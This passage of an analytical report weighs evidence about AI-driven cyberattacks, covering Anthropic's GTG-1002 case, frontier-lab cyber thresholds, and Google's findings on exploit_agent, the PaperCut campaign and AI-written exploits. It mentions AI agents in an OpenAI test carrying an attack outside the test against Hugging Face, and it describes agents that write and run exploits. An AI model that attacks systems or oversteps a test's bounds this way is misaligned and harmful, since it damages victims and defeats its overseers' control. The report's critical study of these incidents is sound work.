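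The comparison supports the view that a list of techniques misses what was unusual about the operation. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used AI to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 did. The risk score is weaker evidence because it is Anthropic's own measure and includes points for using tools that let a model act by itself, so a group that relied on an agent was bound to score high on that part. However, 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, so most of them would have earned the same points.

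Guru and colleagues also provide better evidence of autonomy than the speed of the requests. They report that the AI adapted its approach when it encountered unexpected kinds of internal systems, and that it used keys found on one system to reach others. Mayoral-Vilches requires an autonomous system to adapt to the unforeseen, and a fixed script would probably have stopped when it reached the unexpected systems.

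In the database example from November 2025, the AI downloads the results itself, and a person then approves the final selection. Guru and colleagues, in the later account, give people a larger part in the download: they report that a person directed the final transfer to the attackers' machine. The two accounts may describe different victims or different copies of the data. If they describe the same download, the November account overstated the AI's independence in the step that mattered most to the victim.

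This provides some of the requested detail, but all of it still comes from the company that wrote the original report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Where companies draw the line

AI companies have written rules about how capable a model may become before they must add safeguards or hold it back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a comparison by an industry body, finds that most of the cyber rules test whether a model would significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, whether it could carry out a whole attack by itself, or both. Nearly every company also treats a model's ability to find and exploit zero-days as a warning sign.

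OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies most on autonomy. A model qualifies as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI was preparing for each new model to reach this level, partly because its models could work by themselves for longer.

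A model can qualify for the higher rating, Critical, in either of two ways. One is to develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". The first sets a standard for the exploits but requires autonomy in only one part of a break-in, while the second requires autonomy throughout.

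Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a Google DeepMind model crosses the cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. "Uplift" means help beyond what people could manage without generative AI. Autonomy is not part of the threshold, so a model that only advised human hackers could cross it if they did enough damage with the advice.

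Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer has a cyber threshold. Its table of dangerous capabilities, as revised in July, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. In February, shortly before Anthropic rewrote the policy, the Frontier Model Forum still listed a cyber entry for it, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". This wording covered both models that help human attackers and models that attack on their own. Anthropic now deals with hacking in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models into tiers for that risk and others.

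| Threshold | Autonomy | Exploit quality | Help to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Yes | Partly | Indirectly |
| OpenAI, Critical, by exploits | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Critical, by whole attacks | Yes | Partly | No |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, until early 2026 | Either this or help | As an example | Either this or autonomy |

A model that could do what Claude did for GTG-1002 would be judged differently under these rules. Google would have to estimate the extra harm, and could ignore the points where people gave approval, except where they limited the damage. The model would meet OpenAI's High threshold only if an operation that stops for approval still counts as "end-to-end". It would probably not meet the Critical threshold, because the attackers used familiar methods and people stepped in several times.

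### When a word decides a release

OpenAI's rules require safeguards against misuse before a model rated High goes on sale. For a model rated Critical, they also require safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, and it released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of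 testers.

In the same announcement, OpenAI explained the rating in plain terms, saying that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", a phrase it repeated in its *Safety overview* (2026). This is a looser condition than "without human intervention", because operators can intervene without guiding each step, as GTG-1002's did.

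In the browser test, Astra built its first chain of exploits without a correction from anyone, but against a browser that lacked some of its usual defences. It succeeded against the official release only after people had spotted the problem and asked it to adapt. On the strictest reading, neither result shows a model beating a fully defended browser without human intervention. The rating did not depend on this test alone, because OpenAI had other evidence, including new flaws that Astra combined to take full control of a well-defended operating system. But a company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could still have used the strict reading to argue that the evidence fell short.

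Whether a strict definition of autonomy protects people therefore depends on where it is used. When a company advertises an "autonomous" product, Mayoral-Vilches's rule that a product isn't autonomous if a person can veto its actions at any point keeps buyers from trusting it too much. If a safety threshold used the same rule, the safeguards wouldn't apply to a model that needs one click of approval, even though the click would hardly slow an attacker down. OpenAI's looser wording is more cautious for that purpose.

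Thresholds that leave out autonomy are still open to dispute. Google's depends on what counts as "sufficient" help and "severe" harm, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have no agreed meaning for the similar word "significant". A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes the danger in terms of lower barriers for attackers and greater impact, so one company can use both kinds of test.

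A numerical threshold would leave less room for interpretation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that an AI evaluation group wrote for an imaginary developer, sets one for models that could carry out damaging attacks by themselves for no more than human experts would cost. A model reaches the threshold when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Two evaluators using the same challenges could check this and get the same answer, but they could still disagree about which challenges resemble a real attack.

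## Judging reports of real attacks

Evaluators can repeat a benchmark and compare results, but nobody can rerun a real attack. In a benchmark, researchers choose the target, decide what the system may know, define success and record every command. Investigators of a real attack usually arrive afterward and find only traces, such as a script, some network logs or a server the attacker forgot to secure. It is still worth asking what the system produced, what it started with, whether it succeeded and what people did, but some of those questions may be impossible to answer.

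Investigators also see different parts of an attack. An AI company can read what a customer typed into its model, but it may never learn what happened on the victim's computers. A firm that cleans up after break-ins can examine those computers, but it may never learn what the attacker typed into a model. Google is unusually well placed to see both because it makes the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. But it can't read the records when an attacker uses another company's model or runs one privately.

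Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVEs and check exploits. The prompts are good evidence of what the group wanted from a model, but they don't show that any of the exploits worked on a victim.

The cases that become public are probably not typical either, since careless attackers are easier to catch. Two of the AI systems that Google described later in 2026 were discovered because their operators had left servers open to the internet.

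### A script with an invented severity score

The May report also described the first case in which Google believed AI had helped develop a zero-day exploit held by attackers. Criminals were planning to use it against many targets at once. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. An attacker still needed a valid username and password to get in.

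Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The script had long explanatory comments, detailed help menus and the tidy layout of a textbook example. It also included a made-up CVSS score, a rating from 0 to 10 for the severity of a vulnerability. The score is the most convincing clue, because a criminal has little reason to rate a secret flaw, while a language model imitating published security reports might well do so.

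Finding clues like these is much more informative than not finding them. Suppose that 20% of AI-written exploits and 1% of human-written ones contain an invented score, and that an investigator starts out thinking both origins equally likely. Out of 100 exploits of each kind, 20 AI-written ones and one human-written one would contain a score. If the investigator finds a score, the chance that AI wrote the exploit is

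20 ÷ (20 + 1) ≈ 95%.

If there is no score, the chance is

80 ÷ (80 + 99) ≈ 45%,

which is hardly different from the 50% at the start. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the imbalance is likely to be real, because anyone can delete a comment before using a script. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* makes a similar observation, that Google could identify this script because its makers had left such obvious signs in it. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, told CyberScoop that other AI-developed exploits probably existed. That is plausible, but a clean-looking exploit is no evidence for it.

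The style of the code also can't show who found the flaw. A person could have found it by reading the program, then asked a chatbot to write the script or tidy their own rough version.

Google also cited the type of flaw as evidence. The tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the program's own security check. Software that feeds a program unusual inputs and waits for a crash tends to miss such mistakes, while language models are good at noticing them. But people who read code notice them too, so the type of flaw is stronger evidence against discovery by the older tools than against discovery by a person.

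If the model both found the flaw and wrote the exploit, it did the most demanding kind of exploit work, though the flaw may have been fairly simple. It did much less if it only wrote up a person's discovery. Google said that a model helped "support the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw, which could mean either of these or something in between. The script isn't enough to tell how much a person directed the work.

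There is also no public evidence that anyone used the exploit on a victim. Google alerted the tool's maker and said that its discovery "may have prevented" the planned attack. The evidence therefore supports calling this an AI-assisted zero-day exploit, but not a zero-day attack.

### Autonomous parts of an attack

Google Threat Intelligence Group was already using the word "autonomous" in May, though for other kinds of work. One of its examples was PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program. It sends a description of the screen's contents to a Gemini model, which returns the next place to tap or swipe. PROMPTSPY is an agent because its actions depend on what is on the screen, but it runs on a phone that the attacker has already infected and it doesn't write exploits. In another case, a suspected Chinese group used two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, to map a Japanese technology firm's systems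 and check them for vulnerabilities.

In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild", according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. On its own, the title of Google's report, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page as *From Prompting to Autonomy*, could give readers the opposite impression.

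One case in the September report came fairly close. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud computing account and set up a group of AI agents there. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a file of instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of other people's passwords and keys in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed errors and switched network addresses "without manual intervention".

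This fits Google's statement if "fully autonomous" refers to the whole attack. The attacker had already gained access to the cloud account and decided what to steal, and the agents then collected it. Some of the other cases were at an earlier stage. One group linked to China had used Gemini to design an automated attack system, but Google saw only attempts to build it and disabled the group's accounts.

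Google's September statement also covered only what Google had seen. An autonomous system could have been running on a server that nobody had found. Google announced in November that it had discovered such a system, but attackers may already have had one before the September statement.

### What Google found on the server

The November report came out on the 16th. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* gives its title as *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Google had found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers prepare their tools. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* explains that the system used several language models, including some of the most advanced. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch,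 looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it. Google said attackers had automated this work "without a human in the loop for the first time".

This is patch-based exploit generation, which Brumley and colleagues automated in 2008 for some simpler flaws. NDTV points out that the targets are N-days rather than zero-days, so the "vulnerability discovery" in Google's announcement mostly means working out which flaw a programmer has just fixed.

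According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google said language models are well suited to this because an attacker can point one at a small set of material, such as the two versions of the code, the release notes, security research and any published proof of concept. A search for zero-days has to cover much more. But if exploit_agent had a published proof of concept to work from, it may sometimes have adapted an exploit instead of writing one. Nobody outside Google can check whether it did without the system's logs.

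Its targets were probably also easier than the browsers and operating systems in the hardest benchmarks. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent*, one of the more careful outside accounts, reports that the server held an analysis of access control in Spectra, an add-on for the website software WordPress. Flaws in access control let visitors do things the site should refuse. Exploiting one doesn't normally require defeating randomized memory addresses, which browser attacks often have to do. The analysis shows that a person or program was studying Spectra's code, but not that an attack on it succeeded.

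The public evidence is stronger for some parts of the operation than for others.

| Part of the break-in | What Google found | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Victim data suggesting an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites | Whether a person or the system chose them |
| Finding the flaw | A system that compares patched and unpatched code | How often it identified the right flaw |
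| Writing the exploit | A system that drafts exploits | How many of them worked |
| Running the exploit | A system that runs them without asking for approval | Which sites it broke into, if any |
| Exploring and keeping access | Scripts for mapping networks, guessing passwords and controlling web servers | Whether exploit_agent or a person ran them |
| Taking data | Data stolen from victims | How the attackers obtained it |

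The stolen data shows that the server's operator had real victims. The operator may have broken into their systems with exploit_agent, with the password-guessing scripts also found on the server, or in some other way. NDTV notes that Google did not explicitly tie any particular exploit from the system to the stolen data. Google also did not name the victims or publish the number of successful break-ins.

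Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee went further in an interview with Information Age, saying this was Google's first example of attackers using language models to automate the whole sequence from discovery to exploitation, "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously told the magazine that the system was set up to go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in". The public evidence supports only Costello's description, though Vanderlee may have seen evidence that Google did not publish.

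There is little evidence of who ran the system. Comments in its configuration file were in Russian, and one labelled the language model keys as for an "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests an early trial. According to NTN24, another comment was an instruction to enter the keys "here, not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant's advice to its user, so a model may have written the file. In that case, the Russian would reflect the language someone used with the assistant. Cybersecurity360 is right that the comments are not reliable evidence of where the operator came from.

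### Hundreds of exploits that did not work

A system that writes and runs exploits may still fail most of the time. The rush to exploit two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, shows how easy it is to publish exploit code that does nothing useful.

Researchers at the security company Calif found the PHP flaws in August 2026. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes Daniel Card, a critic of Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, who says the researchers used an AI model but that a person decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Details leaked before the planned announcement, and PHP's developers rushed out the patches on 21 October. In some setups, the flaws could let an outsider take control of a server without logging in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not install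 the patches to take their systems offline.

Hundreds of supposed proofs of concept that did not work then appeared online, and security teams had to check them while also looking for real attacks. Google thinks language models probably wrote them, according to NTN24. That is reasonable given how many appeared so quickly, but it is again an inference from the results, since nobody has published records of how people made them.

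The number of attempted attacks was even more misleading. Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* and a Czech report from the following day. Much of the traffic was scanning, and security companies had not confirmed a single successful attack, although more than 34 million PHP installations were still vulnerable.

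The flaws were exploitable. The same report says researchers at VulnCheck had built a working exploit, which combined the two flaws to get around randomized memory addresses. A few days later, Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported the first confirmed success by attackers, against a honeypot, a decoy server a researcher had set up to record attacks. The attackers first made the server leak part of its memory, then used what they learned to run a command. A script that skipped the first step could look convincing but would probably fail on most servers, because it would lack the memory addresses it needed.

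About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Card warned that earlier break-ins might still be discovered. The true number of break-ins may be higher, but counting published exploits or attempts would not have helped anyone estimate it.

An exploit that seems to pass a test may still not work. *PoC-Gym* (2026), a study of exploits written by language models, examined exploits that passed an automatic check while running but, on later inspection, had never reached the vulnerable code. Some had the expected result written into them, and others simulated the flaw instead of triggering it. Similarly, a published script may print "target compromised" whatever happens.

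Neither PHP nor *PoC-Gym* gives a failure rate for exploit_agent. Because exploit_agent ran its exploits on live websites, it could in principle learn from the sites' responses, which someone who writes a script without testing it can't do. But Google has not published the share of these exploits that worked, and it would be a mistake to assume that exploit_agent produced a working exploit for every patch it examined.

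### A campaign with counted victims

The evidence is quite different for a campaign in August 2026 against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, attackers combined two flaws in the program to run commands without logging in, and began the campaign four days after the flaws became public. NDTV reports that the security company GreyNoise found the attackers had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries, and had stolen passwords or similar credentials from 280 victims.

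The attackers used hundreds of AI agents, built with OpenAI's Codex harness and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's machine in just under four hours. Later, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The four-hour figure is better evidence of what AI contributed, because an ordinary script can send a finished exploit to many targets in seconds. Developing, testing and launching an exploit within four hours is much harder, although the agents did not have to discover the flaws, which were already public.

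There is good evidence that the PaperCut campaign caused harm, but less evidence of how independently the agents worked. Cybersecurity360 adds that the fast appearance of an exploit doesn't show that a model carried out every phase of the campaign. For exploit_agent, Google described a process with no human approval but did not publicly connect it to a particular break-in. Combining the two cases could easily give the impression that a fully autonomous system broke into hundreds of organisations, which neither case supports.

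### Fully automated exploitation and fully autonomous attacks

Google's November report seems to contradict itself. It said attackers had fully automated finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it also forecast that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge in the next three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That would be between about mid-February and mid-May 2027.

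The announcement covers the part of an attack from comparing two versions of a program to running an exploit, while the forecast covers a whole intrusion, which also includes getting further into the network, avoiding detection and reaching the attacker's goal. A system can do the first part without help and then hand over to a person. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* correctly reports that there was no human involvement "in those stages". TechRadar's headline omits that limit and says that Google claims to have seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack. Google also blurred the distinction by declaring that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", according to NDTV.

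Tools that cover every stage of an attack already exist. One is ARTEX, an open-source framework intended for authorised security testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it manages several agents that can scan a target, get in, gain higher privileges, move through the network and complete the attacker's objective. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors.

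But a list of what a tool can do doesn't show what it did in a particular attack. An operator might use ARTEX to scan a company and then do the rest by hand, or might approve each stage as GTG-1002's operators did. According to NTN24, investigators saw one attacker use a platform based on a similar tool, PentAGI, to scan organisations in Asia. Such scanning is a use of the tool against real targets, but it doesn't show whether the tool could have completed the attack alone.

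Google's forecast also depends on what "sophisticated" means. Today's frameworks mostly exploit simple vulnerabilities, and Google says they "trade stealth for velocity", leaving recognisable traces in network traffic and code. A system that left such traces but got through every stage at a poorly defended company would be fully autonomous, but Google might not count it as sophisticated. Unless Google says beforehand what would count, people could disagree in May about whether the forecast came true.

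All of these cases began with someone who wanted to break into something. But nobody told the AI agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test to attack Hugging Face. Although people set up the test, the agents took the attack outside it, so a report limited to a human attacker's instructions would omit what happened.

### How far to trust Google

Most news coverage of exploit_agent relies on Google's own account, so multiple articles about it are not independent evidence. Google also sells security products. NDTV points out that Google promoted its AI Threat Defense service alongside the November findings, and Hultquist used the occasion to argue that defenders will have to use their own AI agents or risk falling behind.

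This is a reason to look for independent evidence, but not to dismiss the report. In September, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous systems in real attacks, and a company that only wanted to alarm its customers would have had little reason to mention that. In November it acknowledged that the new tools are easy to detect and that many AI-written exploits fail. Hultquist told reporters that attackers mostly weren't using groundbreaking methods and were still going after known, unfixed flaws. The FBI's alert and GreyNoise's investigation support the broader claim that criminals are using AI agents in real attacks, though neither confirms how exploit_agent worked.

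Google's statistics can't confirm it either. The 2026 average of 11 exploited zero-days a month includes 22 in August, as Help Net Security reports. If the average covers January to August, the first seven months had

(8 × 11 − 22) ÷ 7 ≈ 9.4

zero-days a month, only slightly more than the eight a month in 2025. Most of the increase would then come from a single month, and exploit_agent was in any case built for flaws that already had patches.

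Google could settle the main uncertainty, without publishing any attack code, by releasing a timeline for one victim. It would show when the patch came out, when exploit_agent drafted its exploit, when the exploit ran and when the first stolen file left the victim's server. If the timeline matched the victim's own logs and contained no human commands, it would show that the system had carried out a real break-in by itself, at least up to the theft of the first file.
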